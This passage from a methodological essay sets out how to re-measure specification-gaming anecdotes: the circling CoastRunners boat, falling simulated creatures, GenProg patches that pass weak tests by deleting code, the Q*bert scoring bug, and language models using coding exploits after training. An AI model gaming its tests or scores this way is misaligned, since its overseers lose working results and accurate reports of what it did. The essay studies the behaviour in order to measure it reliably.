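A trained agent would count as gaming if more than half of its 20 test episodes did, and the result would be the share of separately trained agents that counted. The two conditions give four outcomes:

| | Finished | Did not finish |
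|---|---|---|
| Score at or above the human median | good race | gaming |
| Score below the human median | poor race | failure, or a loop that doesn't pay |

The bottom-right cell, where the boat circles but earns fewer points than it would by racing, is a near miss that needs closer examination. The boat may have learned to circle for some reason other than the score, as the bicycle may have done.

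This rule misclassifies a boat as gaming if it races properly, hits nearly every target and crashes ten metres before the line, because its score is high and it didn't finish. The experimenter could instead require that the boat covered less than half the course, but OpenAI didn't report how far along the course the lagoon is. If it is past the halfway point, the new rule would miss the behaviour in the anecdote. A better second condition might be that the boat made almost no net progress during the last third of the episode. A boat that crashed early and stayed put would also meet this condition, but it would be unlikely to have a high score.

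Before training any agents, the experimenter can find many such errors with little effort by writing scripts that race, loop, and crash near the line, then checking their labels. The scripted loop also serves as a positive control.

The criterion omits the lagoon and the three targets because an agent that circled somewhere else would still support the general claim that the score rewards looping. To confirm the reported episode, the experimenter would need a second label based on the boat's position and the targets it hit.

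### Creatures that fall over

The stated objective for Sims's creatures was speed over ten simulated seconds, and the intended result was movement they could sustain. An experimenter could let the best creature from each finished population continue for another ten seconds. A walker should cover roughly as much ground again, while a creature that has fallen over should lie still.

The rule might therefore label a population as gaming if its best creature is at least twice as fast as the median creature of the first generation, but covers less than a tenth as much ground in the second ten seconds as in the first ten. The population is the unit of analysis because its creatures are related and often share the same trick.

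This rule would wrongly include a walker that trips in the ninth second. Repeating the test with the muscles switched off would identify many of these cases, since a tall pole falls just as far without muscles and a walker goes almost nowhere. But the muscle test can't replace the first one, because Krcah's pole-vaulters began with a kick, and a similar creature might stay upright without its muscles. The experimenter would also have to decide beforehand whether somersaulting for twenty seconds counts as a gait or an exploit.

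### GenProg, where the anecdote became a rate

Researchers have measured how often GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs other programs, games its objective. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, and GenProg evolves patches to the code. A patch's fitness is the number of tests the patched program passes.

Lehman and colleagues report that MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another project, where the fitness function limited the use of processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Two of GenProg's creators, Stephanie Forrest and Westley Weimer, co-wrote Lehman and colleagues' collection, so the source is close to the system, but it doesn't give the number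 of attempts for either story.

GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues applied all 414 reported patches for these defects and ran the patched programs on the original test inputs. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the correct output for every one of these inputs. They then checked whether each plausible patch was correct, meaning that it removed the defect.

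| Standard | Patches | Defects with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by GenProg's test set-up | 414 | 55 |
| Correct output on every test | 110 | 18 |
| Correct repair | 5 | 2 |

Most of the 414 patches passed because the tests relied on what Qi and colleagues call weak proxies. Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, an image-file library, 73 checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal of success, and not that its output was right. The script that ran the tests for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's set-up ran it with the patched version of PHP, so a patch could break that script and still pass.

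Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single change that removed functionality, such as deleting a block of code or returning early from a function. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, and the patch passed by disabling the feature, which is the same kind of shortcut as the empty list. Some patches removed a faulty security check, which reintroduced a known vulnerability.

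The gaming rate depends on what counts as the stated objective. If the objective is acceptance by the test set-up, 409 of 414 patches (99%) gamed it. If it is correct output on every test, 105 of 110 patches (95%) did. For 53 of the 105 defects, GenProg produced accepted patches but no correct one. The patch percentages exclude runs that ended without a patch, so they don't measure the chance that a single run of GenProg will game its tests. The list of defects is also imperfect, since Qi and colleagues found that 36 of the 105 were deliberate changes to a program rather than bugs.

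Deleting code would be a poor criterion for gaming. Qi and colleagues wrote a simple system called Kali that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, slightly more than GenProg on both counts. For two of those three defects, the human developers had also only deleted an if statement. Under a rule based on deletion, these correct repairs would count as gaming.

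Qi and colleagues also repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the incorrect patches, and reran GenProg on every combination of defect and random seed that had led to one. It produced 13 new patches, all incorrect. When they added tests for those, it produced none. Lehman and colleagues write that in their GenProg stories, better fitness functions or restrictions on the programs eventually led to genuine repairs, but for these defects, closing the loopholes only stopped the patches. Qi and colleagues suggest that GenProg's search space may not contain correct patches for most of these defects, or that its search is too weak. Usually only one test failed at the start, so a patch that came closer to a repair without passing that test scored no higher.

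The evidence that most of the patches were wrong is strong. Two of the researchers, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, had developed competing repair systems, but for every plausible GenProg patch they judged incorrect, the team wrote and published a test that exposes the fault. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) reports a similar pattern in different software. Its manual check of 84 patches from three tools, including a Java version of GenProg, found 11 correct. The checkers rated 21 of the 84 as hard to judge or as needing an expert, so the labels for those patches are less certain.

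In a letter to Communications of the ACM responding to a December 2019 article, Rinard complained that GenProg's developers had known of these results since autumn 2014 and that their websites still didn't reflect them. GenProg's developers later described its importance more modestly. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls it an "existence proof" that a program can automatically generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs. Two correctly repaired defects are enough to support that claim, but not the claim that GenProg can repair about half the defects it receives.

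Qi and colleagues could do this work because GenProg's developers had released their patches and test set-up. Qi's team asked repeatedly for the patches from another system, PAR, and never got them. They measured how often GenProg made the same kind of false repair on other programs. They didn't test the sorting program, so the empty list is still an anecdote.

### Three standards of agreement

Once a rerun has produced labels or scores, the experimenter needs a standard for deciding whether they agree with the original. *Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996) distinguishes three standards. Numerical identity means that both programs give exactly the same numbers. Distributional equivalence means that their distributions of results are statistically indistinguishable. Relational equivalence means that both show the same pattern, such as one quantity rising as another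 falls.

They tested these standards by adapting Sugarscape, a complex simulated society, to reproduce Axelrod's simple model of culture. In his model, villages on a grid copy cultural traits from their neighbours until nothing more can change. They copy more readily from neighbours with whom they already share traits. Axelrod's most surprising finding was that as the grid gets larger, the number of separate cultural regions left at the end first rises, then falls.

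Eleven of the twelve comparisons by Axtell and colleagues met the distributional standard. The exception was a 20 × 20 grid, which ended with an average of 16.25 regions in Axelrod's model and 9.23 in Sugarscape. Even there the relation held, since both programs produced fewer regions than on a 10 × 10 grid. The difference probably arose because Sugarscape gave every village one turn per round, while Axelrod's program picked a village at random each time. After the team changed this, all the results matched.

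They also point out that the distributional standard counts a failure to find a difference as agreement, so an experimenter who does fewer runs is more likely to succeed. Suppose an original experiment showed gaming in 8 of 10 runs and a rerun showed it in 2 of 5. The rates are 80% and 40%, but the difference is not significant by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts (p = 0.25). With the same rates in 100 runs each, it would be clearly significant. The experimenter should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and do enough runs to rule it out.

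| Standard | Claim it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical identity | this particular episode happened as reported | replaying a log of the Q*bert exploit |
| Distributional equivalence | this method produces the behaviour at the reported rate | retraining the Q*bert networks many times |
| Relational equivalence | this feature of the objective makes the behaviour more likely | evolving creatures with and without Sims's settling period |

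A claim that a behaviour is only possible in an environment doesn't have to meet any of these standards. Distributional equivalence can't be shown for most of the classic anecdotes because they were published without a rate to compare with. Even for Q*bert, where one of three training runs succeeded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 90%.

Relational equivalence requires much less information from the original report. For the boat race, an experimenter could measure r and S, then train one group of agents with a time limit well below S/r and another with a limit well above it. If OpenAI's explanation is right, and the agents learn well enough to find both strategies, only the second group should prefer the lagoon. This test would work even if the length of OpenAI's episodes remains unknown.

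## What a failed rerun shows

Suppose an experimenter evolves twenty populations under Sims's original score, and none produces a creature that falls over to gain speed. This doesn't refute Sims's report of what happened in his own runs, because a behavior can appear in some runs and not in twenty others.

The twenty runs still give an upper bound on how often the behaviour is likely to occur under the rerun's conditions. They can also make the original report less believable, but only if the rerun was close enough to the original that the behaviour should have appeared.

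### The highest rate that fits zero occurrences

Assume that every run has the same probability p of showing the behaviour, and that the outcome of one run doesn't affect the others. A single run misses with probability 1 − p, so n runs all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

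For n = 20, the limit is 1 − 0.861 = 0.139, or about 14%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of all twenty runs missing would be less than 5%.

| Runs, all without the behaviour | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For large n the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical statisticians call this the Rule of Three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it for n above 30, as a reminder to surgeons who report a series of operations with no deaths or complications.

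Solving the same equation for n gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

To have at least a 95% chance of seeing an outcome once, a rerun needs 9 independent runs if the outcome's true rate is 30%, 29 if it is 10%, and 299 if it is 1%. Ferguson and Lalejini's complete solutions, which arose in 0.3% of populations, would take 998 runs.

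The limit applies only to the conditions of the rerun. None of Miconi and Channon's 15 runs produced a faller, which gives a limit of 18%, but their scoring penalised falling. The runs therefore place no limit on how often creatures fall under a score like Sims's first one. On Q*bert, apparently none of the three networks trained with OpenAI's algorithm found the scoring bug, which gives a limit of 63%.

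The limit is also not an estimate of the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback's *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002) shows how confusing the two can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The Rule of Three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000, and treating that limit as the actual rate gives her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. The paper's own estimate of 1/14,000, based on information about the test and medical advice, gives a 5.3% chance, so the seemingly cautious limit understates her chance by about two-thirds.

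An experimenter planning a second rerun could make a similar mistake by putting the 14% limit into the formula for n. The formula gives 20 runs, the same number as in the first rerun, which found nothing. If the true rate is 2%, another 20 runs will probably find nothing either.

The limit also does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 14%. That claim requires a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible rates before the runs. If all rates are equally likely beforehand, 20 runs without the behaviour give a 95% probability that the rate is below 13.3%, which is close to 14%. But Winkler and colleagues show that other priors that statisticians consider neutral give much lower figures, some close to zero.

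### How much to doubt the anecdote

Whether to believe the original report is a separate question, and the answer depends on how faithful the rerun is. Suppose a reader thinks an anecdote is 95% likely to be true because the witness is reliable. If it is true, a faithful rerun shows the behaviour in 30% of runs. If it is false, or if the rerun is unfaithful (for instance, because it uses the wrong time step), the behaviour never appears. The experimenter does 20 runs and doesn't see it.

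If the rerun is faithful with probability f, the probability of this result when the anecdote is true is

(1 − f) + f × 0.7²⁰.

The second term is tiny, because 0.7²⁰ is about 0.0008. If the anecdote is false, the probability of seeing nothing is 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the rerun that the anecdote is true are the odds before it, here 95 to 5 or 19 to 1, multiplied by the probability of seeing nothing if the anecdote is true and divided by the probability of seeing nothing if it is false.

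With f = 0.5, the new odds are 19 × 0.5004, or about 9.5 to 1, so belief in the anecdote only falls from 95% to about 90%. With f = 0.95, they are 19 × 0.0508, or about 0.96 to 1, and belief falls to about 49%. The same calculation shows how much the failure should reduce confidence in the rerun itself:

| Rerun faithful, before | Anecdote true, after | Rerun faithful, after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 5% |
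| 80% | 79% | 17% |
| 95% | 49% | 49% |
| 99% | 17% | 83% |
| 100% | 1.5% | 100% |

In the first row, the failure lowers confidence in the rerun much more than in the anecdote. The reader had strong reasons to believe the witness and only even odds that the rerun was faithful, so an unfaithful rerun is the more likely explanation.

More runs hardly help. At f = 0.95, even a million runs without the behaviour would leave belief at just under 49%. This is because the remaining doubt is about whether the rerun was faithful, and all the runs share any flaw it has. After the first twenty runs, the experimenter would do better to compare the simulator with the original.

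The figures rest on several assumptions, and some matter a great deal. The next table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | Belief after, if f = 0.5 | Belief after, if f = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 90% | 49% |
| True rate is 10% | 91% | 76% |
| True rate is 1% | 95% | 94% |
| Unfaithful reruns of a true anecdote show the behaviour in 10% of runs | 54% | 11% |
| Even if the story is false, the behaviour has an even chance of being real, at the same rate | 93% | 65% |
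| Belief before the rerun is 60% | 43% | 7% |

The biggest problem is that anecdotes seldom give the behaviour's true rate. If it occurs in 1% of runs, failing to see it in 20 runs is almost no evidence against the anecdote, even if the rerun is nearly perfect. Taking the rate from the original report is also risky. Uri Simonsohn explains in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size* (2013) that published results overstate effects because researchers can publish mainly positive results. People heard about the Q*bert networks because one of the three found the bug. Anyone who took one in three as the true rate would plan eight runs. If the rate were really 5%, all eight would miss the bug about 66% of the time.

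The assumption about unfaithful reruns has the opposite effect. If a trick comes from the objective, as falling over does, its absence would count heavily against the story even in a rough rerun. The original assumption fits better when a trick depends on one bug.

The 20 results may also not be independent. If they are test games played by a single trained network, they count as one run for a claim about training. Belief at f = 0.95 then falls only to 93%, and the upper limit on the rate is 95% instead of 14%.

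A prior of 95% is high compared with the record of ordinary research. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, report that 90 of 190 published claims in the social and behavioural sciences, or 47%, held up when other researchers tested them. But an existence claim with a first-hand witness and a video is much easier to believe than a claim that an effect holds for people in general. For a website comment with no video, a prior of 60% might be more suitable, and a good failed rerun would then do real damage to the claim.

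### Which assumption failed?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the underlying problem in the early twentieth century. He argued that a hypothesis predicts nothing by itself (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). Scientists derive each prediction from the hypothesis together with many auxiliary assumptions, such as assumptions about how their instruments work. When the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

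One of Duhem's examples was Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault found the opposite. Many physicists concluded that the particle theory was false. Duhem replied that the experiment counted against the whole system of assumptions behind the prediction, and that physicists could have built another system around particles that agreed with Foucault's result.

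In a rerun of the boat race, the group would include assumptions about how fast the targets reappear, which keys the agent can press, how long it trains and how the learning algorithm works, along with the seeds, settings and software versions. If no boat circles, any of these could be responsible. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar current case, in which Qwen 3 language models learned to cheat on coding problems very slowly, if at all, under reinforcement learning. The choice of model family may be the reason. After training on examples of cheating, GPT-OSS 20B used about 25% of new exploits without being asked to, while Qwen 3 32B used fewer than 5%.

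The sociologist Harry Collins gave the problem a sharper form in 1975, three years after he began fieldwork among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. Experimenting takes skill that people can't fully write down, so the only reliable way to tell whether someone did an experiment properly is to see whether it gave the right result. When scientists disagree about what the right result is, they can't use this test, and can argue indefinitely about who did the experiment competently. Collins later named this problem the experimenter's regress, and summarises it in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018).

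Joe Weber claimed early on to have detected gravitational waves, and other physicists found nothing. In Collins's account, the negative results alone did not defeat his claim. Some scientists also worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments counted as competent.

An obvious solution is to calibrate the equipment with a known signal. Physicists could apply electrostatic pulses to a detector like Weber's, a metal bar meant to vibrate when a gravitational wave passed, and see whether it responded. Collins replies that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by questioning whether such a pulse was a good substitute for a gravitational wave. Allan Franklin criticised this analysis in 1994. Collins answered that he had never said Weber's critics were irrational or that replication was impossible.

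The regress is less of a threat to software reruns. An experimenter can compare two physics engines or measure the delay in a game without knowing whether any agent has gamed the score. These checks are evidence of competence that doesn't depend on the disputed result. But Collins's objection to the pulses has a counterpart here. A script that performs an exploit shows that the environment rewards it, not that the learning algorithm could have found it. The learner is therefore the hardest part of a rerun to check independently.

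### When a failure should count

Nosek and Errington call a study a replication if a result that agrees with the earlier claim would increase confidence in that claim and a result that disagrees would reduce it, regardless of how closely the study copies the original procedure. If agreement would increase confidence but disagreement would not reduce it, they call the study a test of generalisability, which checks how widely the claim applies.

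By this standard, several of the reruns in the record are not replications. If Krcah's creatures had jumped properly, nobody would have doubted that Sims's had fallen over. OpenAI's account of its boat would likewise have been just as credible if Çağatan and Zhao's language models had driven perfect laps around the gridworld. Training an agent for long enough in a recovered CoastRunners container would, however, test that account.

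The abstract of Simonsohn's *Small telescopes* (2015) describes a test for failed replications. It separates those that are merely too noisy from those that show that any effect is too small for the original study to have detected. His *Accepting the Null* (2015) illustrates the test with an invented study in which 50 people seem to feel the future. A replication with 125 people finds almost nothing, though it can't rule out a modest effect. With 50 people, the original had less than an 18% chance of detecting an effect that small. The effect might still exist, but the original study was too small to detect it except by luck.

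Simonsohn compares averages, but his method can be adapted to counts. His threshold is the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. For three training runs, as in the Q*bert experiment, the equivalent is a success rate of 1 − (2/3)^(1/3), or 12.6% per run, which gives a one-in-three chance that at least one run finds the bug. Twenty reruns that all failed to find it would put the upper limit on the rate at 13.9%, just above the threshold, while 23 would put it at 12.2%, just below. Falling below the threshold would suggest that the original team was lucky or that the rerun differed in some way, but not that the team imagined the bug.

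Counting a rare behaviour this way takes over seven times as many runs as the original. For comparisons of averages, Simonsohn's blog, Data Colada, puts the figure at 2.5 times the original sample for an 80% chance of accepting that there is no effect. The adapted test also needs the number of original runs, which most anecdotes leave out. If Sims had evolved 100 populations, he would have had a one-in-three chance of seeing a trick that occurs in 0.4% of populations, and ruling out that rate would take 739 unsuccessful reruns.

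Statisticians don't agree on where to draw such a line. In one psychology replication that Simonsohn discusses, the original study found an enormous effect with 99 participants, and the replication found a small one with 14. By his test, the replication is inconclusive because 14 people are too few. Under a Bayesian test based on the expectation that the replication will resemble the original, the same data count as strong support for no effect. Simonsohn prefers his own line but describes the choice as a matter of taste.

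### Can every failure be excused?

If a failed rerun doesn't show which assumption was wrong, a defender of the anecdote can always blame the rerun. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, list many such excuses: the second team made a mistake, an assistant wrote down the wrong number, or the effect needs conditions that nobody has identified yet. They cite the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that anyone with enough imagination can save any theory by adjusting the assumptions around it. Nosek and Errington also accept that nobody can be certain an earlier finding was false.

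Earp and Trafimow respond that a replication can be informative without being conclusive. In the fidelity example, this depends on keeping the estimate of fidelity agreed before the runs. Suppose a defender agrees beforehand that the rerun is 95% likely to be faithful, but says after it fails that it was only 50% likely. Belief in the anecdote then goes back up from 49% to 90% without any new evidence. The original calculation had already lowered confidence in the rerun from 95% to 49% because of the failure, so lowering it again for the same reason counts the failure twice.

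The experimenter therefore has to check and record how faithful the rerun is to the original before knowing the result. *The best time to argue about what a replication means?* (2020) recommends that the original researchers and the replicators agree on the design and state their expectations in advance. This isn't always possible with the classic anecdotes. Lenat, for example, has died. But an experimenter can still publish the checks and ask critics to object before the runs begin.

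Some faults in a rerun become apparent only after it fails, and it would be wrong to ignore them. Otto Loewi showed with frog hearts that the vagus nerve acts by releasing a chemical, later identified as acetylcholine. He and others then failed to repeat the result. Nosek and Errington explain that he had used winter frogs, whose hearts respond strongly to the chemical, while the failed attempts had used summer frogs. Although this explanation came after the failures, researchers could test it on new frogs, and later experiments supported the revised claim.

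Astronomers have made both good and bad excuses of this kind. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, they blamed an unknown planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, which did not exist. Einstein's general relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit. Nobody could have told which excuse was right from its form, but astronomers could test both by looking for the predicted planet.

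An excuse for a failed rerun should meet the same standard. If someone says the boat didn't circle because the connection was too slow, the boat should circle again in new runs with less delay. If it doesn't, the excuse has failed too. Repeated failures of this sort never prove the original report was false, but they keep narrowing the conditions under which the claim could hold. Nosek and Errington note that a claim can eventually become irrelevant this way, because nobody can say when it should hold.

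### Successful reruns need the same scrutiny

An experimenter who wants to see the behaviour can usually keep adjusting the settings until it appears. The result supports the claim that the behaviour can occur under those settings, but it is poor evidence of how often it occurs. Suppose the true rate is 10% under each of ten settings, and the experimenter does five runs with each. There is a 57% chance that at least one setting will show the behaviour in two or more of its five runs. If that happens and the experimenter reports only the best setting, readers will see a rate of 40% or higher.

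Fresh runs with the chosen settings and new seeds would correct this, provided the experimenter reports all of them. The number of settings tried also matters, because a behaviour that appears in one of ten settings after a deliberate search supports a narrower claim than one that appears in all ten.

Tuning also weakens a rerun as a test of the anecdote. An experimenter who would have kept tuning until the behaviour appeared would never have reported a failure, so the study doesn't meet Nosek and Errington's definition of a replication. Experimenters can legitimately change the settings to match the original, but not to make the creatures fall over, unless they only want to show that falling is possible.

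Selective reporting has the same effect across a whole field. In an anonymous survey that Earp and Trafimow cite, 67% of psychologists admitted to reporting only the studies that "worked", and 54% admitted to claiming that they had predicted an unexpected finding. These figures don't measure what happens in machine learning, but a researcher who reruns an anecdote faces a similar temptation, because a video of a circling boat attracts more attention than twenty runs in which the boat finishes the race or crashes.

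Journals can add to the problem by rejecting replications. In 2011 Daryl Bem published experiments that seemed to show extrasensory perception, and three independent replications found no such effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results*, four journals, including the one that had published Bem's paper, rejected the replications because they were not original research. If thirty laboratories each tried once to reproduce an anecdote and only the three that succeeded published, readers would see three confirmations and no failures, although the behaviour had appeared in only one attempt in ten.

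## A protocol for a credible re-measurement

Deciding in advance what to measure, how many runs to do and what to publish prevents an experimenter from tuning a rerun until the behaviour appears, or quietly dropping the rerun if it doesn't. The protocol has nine steps, most of them before the first run that counts.

### The nine steps

1. Trace the anecdote to its first source and ask the authors what they kept. Retellings have turned the boat race into an Atari game and the bicycle's wide circles into tiny ones, so an experimenter who relies on one may test a claim that nobody made. The request should cover code, settings, seeds, saved networks or genomes, and recordings. It should also ask how many runs showed nothing odd, since anecdotes usually leave this out. Code that no longer runs is still useful. In *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation*, López-Ibáñez, Branke and Paquete (2021)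 point out that it can fill gaps in a published description.

2. Write down the claim and the criterion, and post both publicly with a date. Otherwise the experimenter can move the threshold after seeing the scores, or switch from a frequency claim to an existence claim when the behaviour turns out to be rare.

3. Choose the grade of rerun. López-Ibáñez and colleagues sort reruns by whether they change the code and data, the random factors (such as seeds) or the fixed factors (such as parameter settings). If a rerun changes all three and fails, nobody can tell which change was responsible. They advise working backwards after such a failure, by restoring the original settings first, then the original code, and finally the original seeds if possible.

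4. Freeze the environment, so that an update can't change the experiment halfway through or stop others from repeating it. Lin and Zhang (2020), in *Reproducibility is a Process, not an Achievement*, retested seven search engines that researchers had packaged in 2015 so that one script would reproduce each engine's results. Four years later, five still gave the same or similar results on a server bought in 2017, but only one worked on a server bought in 2019. The causes included a newer compiler, a newer version of Java and a dead download link.

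5. Reproduce an ordinary result from the original before looking for the anomaly. A learner that can't reach the original's normal scores may miss an exploit because it learns badly. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested how well AI agents reproduce machine-learning papers. Agents that succeeded after rebuilding a method had first checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper, before spending computing time on it.

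6. Run a scripted exploit as a positive control. If the script scores as expected and the criterion labels it correctly, then the exploit exists in this environment and the experimenter can detect it. Without this check, twenty runs on the wrong version of a game would look like twenty genuine failures. A script that plays normally should get the opposite label.

7. Fix the number of runs and the settings to vary. An experimenter without a fixed number can stop as soon as the behaviour appears, which inflates its rate. The number should depend on the lowest rate worth detecting.

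8. Label episodes without knowing which condition they came from. Someone who expects more gaming in one group will tend to settle doubtful cases that way.

9. Publish every run, with action logs and replays, whatever the result. Readers can then apply another criterion, and they can see the failures as well as the successes. A second person should first rerun the analysis on a clean machine.

Steps 5 and 6 also counter a bias that López-Ibáñez and colleagues describe. Researchers check their code much more carefully when a result disappoints them than when it pleases them, so errors that produce good results are more likely to survive. Someone hoping to see a circling boat will debug the program when the boat races properly and may stop debugging once it circles. Both steps make the experimenter look for faults before seeing the result.

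### What existing institutions provide

Preregistration, in which researchers post hypotheses and plans before an experiment, covers steps 2 and 7. In a registered report, a journal also has the plan reviewed in advance and gives some assurance that it will publish the results. This would help replications that journals might otherwise reject as unoriginal. In 2021 López-Ibáñez and colleagues were still proposing both practices for evolutionary computation, and they knew of no journal or conference in the field that required authors to publish code and data.

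The ACM awards badges for steps 4 and 9. One of its journals, *Transactions on Evolutionary Learning and Optimization*, offers badges for making code and data available, for their quality, and for results that a reviewer has reproduced with them. It didn't offer the badge for replication with new code because it judged that writing the code would take too much effort. Old anecdotes whose code is missing need this kind of replication.

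For the Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge, ReScience told participants to put their old program in a repository unchanged, record each later edit separately, and submit the repository to Software Heritage, an archive for source code. Readers can then distinguish the original code from the repairs, which is difficult with the surviving copy of Axelrod's tournament. Lin and Zhang recommend Zenodo, an archive that gives files permanent identifiers, for the external files a program needs.

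ReScience C, the journal behind the challenge, publishes new implementations of earlier computational studies. Reviewers discuss and test each one in public on GitHub, so the journal is the natural place for a reimplemented anecdote. It doesn't seem to receive many submissions. Its list of recent publications has two articles from 2025, both on machine learning, and the next most recent is from 2023. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge recruits people to check recent papers, so most of the classic anecdotes are too old for it.

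People disagree about how long such code needs to keep working. ReScience's founders expected theirs to stop working eventually and thought its long-term value lay in the accompanying article. A reviewer objected in 2017, in PeerJ's *Review History*, that independent readers could then no longer verify a replication. The reviewer guessed that uncontrolled code often lasts only months, code with recorded library versions lasts several years, and a full container could last decades. Lin and Zhang also recommend containers but warn that Docker will become obsolete. For a specification-gaming anecdote, the reviewer's concern is the more serious, because the behaviour may depend on a bug that the article doesn't describe.

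### The Q*bert bug from start to finish

The bug that gave a network nearly a million points in Q*bert suits a full re-measurement because the game, the emulator and the training code all still exist. Chrabaszcz and colleagues first reported the bug in a 2018 paper, and the experimenter would ask them for the three trained networks, the seeds and the number of training iterations. They limited training to ten hours on 400 processors, but today's faster processors would do more training in that time, so a limit on frames would be easier to match. They also saved each network after two hours or a billion frames, whichever came first. If the Q*bert runs took about two hours to reach a billion frames, a limit of 5 billion frames would roughly match the original training.

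The re-measurement tests whether the evolution strategy, with the published settings, produces a network that triggers the scoring bug in some share of training runs. A test game counts as triggering the bug if the score passes 100,000 and the game's memory shows that it is stuck on a level the agent has already completed. The two networks that missed the bug averaged far less, so the exact threshold hardly matters. High scores from repeatedly luring Coily off the pyramid go into a separate category. The experimenter plays 31 test games with each network, one for each possible starting delay, and counts the network if at least one game triggers the bug.

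The rerun uses the original code and library versions with new seeds. Half the networks train with sticky actions, which tests whether finding the bug depends on exact timing. The experimenter must also leave rewards uncapped, as Chrabaszcz and colleagues did. They noticed that their agents sometimes pursued large rewards instead of a game's main objective.

The experimenter can use Seaquest, a submarine game, for the ordinary result. At the two-hour save point, the three original networks averaged 1,307, 1,188 and 1,171 points, or 1,222 overall. Their submarine typically dived to the bottom, shot left and right, and ran out of oxygen. The experimenter might accept the set-up if three new networks average within 20% of 1,222. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' version of OpenAI's algorithm averaged 930 at the same point, just outside this range, so the check has some chance of catching a wrong learning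 algorithm. Using another game also lets the experimenter fix faults without seeing whether the Q*bert bug appears.

For the positive control, the experimenter runs the saved network until it triggers the bug, records the button presses and replays them. The score should climb, the training code should receive the points, and the labelling program should detect the bug. With sticky actions, a fixed recording will usually fail. The experimenter can instead save the game shortly before the level ends and replay the final moves 200 times with different seeds. If ten moves need exact timing, about 11 of the 200 attempts should work.

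The learner needs its own control, such as a short training run that starts from the saved network, which already triggers the bug in some games. If the network stopped triggering the bug during this training, the learner might be unable to keep an exploit even after finding one.

Thirty runs per condition would give a 96% chance of seeing the bug at least once if its true rate is 10%. If none of the 30 runs with the original settings found it, the upper limit on the rate would be 9.5%. If ten did, the 95% interval would be 17% to 53%, still wide but much narrower than the range from the original three runs. Comparing the conditions could reveal only a large difference. If ten runs found the bug in one condition and two in the other, the difference would be significant by Fisher's exact test (p = 0.02), but ten against three would not quite be (p = 0.06).

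The 60 networks play 1,860 test games. A program labels every game, and two people who don't know which condition each game belongs to check every near miss and 100 randomly chosen games. Sticky actions might be visible as odd repeated hops, so the checkers should also guess the condition, and the experimenter should report how often they guess correctly. At one byte per frame and at most 100,000 frames per game, the logs take up less than 190 megabytes, so the experimenter can publish all the games rather than only the interesting ones.

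The costs below assume that a processor-hour costs $0.02 and that each run needs as much processor time as in 2018.

| Work | Processor-hours | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three Seaquest runs and one learner control, two hours each on 400 processors | 3,200 | $64 |
| 30 Q*bert runs with the original settings | 120,000 | $2,400 |
| 30 Q*bert runs with sticky actions | 120,000 | $2,400 |
| 1,860 test games at 0.1 processor-hours each | 186 | $4 |
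| Total computing | 243,386 | $4,868 |
| 20 days of a programmer's time at $600 a day | – | $12,000 |

The total cost is about $17,000. The 60 main runs would take 25 days on 400 processors, and if a processor-hour cost $0.05, computing would cost about as much as the programmer. An experimenter who only wants to confirm that the bug exists can stop after the positive control, which might take a few days and almost no computing.

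### AI agents as reimplementers

The programmer is the largest cost in this estimate, and AI coding agents (language models that write, run and debug programs with little supervision) could do some of the work. Recent tests suggest that these agents are good at running existing code but much less reliable at rebuilding an experiment from its description.

Salunkhe and colleagues describe two older benchmarks at opposite extremes. In CORE-Bench, agents must rerun released code, and recent models have nearly reached the maximum score. In PaperBench (2025), agents must replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code, and their results are graded on criteria that the papers' authors helped write.

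Salunkhe and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 papers from a 2025 conference and tested four agents on it. For each paper, they decided in advance which result to reproduce and what would count as success. The best success rate was 41% when the paper came with code, data and trained models, 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when it had to write the code. The average attempt cost $12.21, including computing, or $66 per confirmed success. They left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so the strongest current agents might do better.

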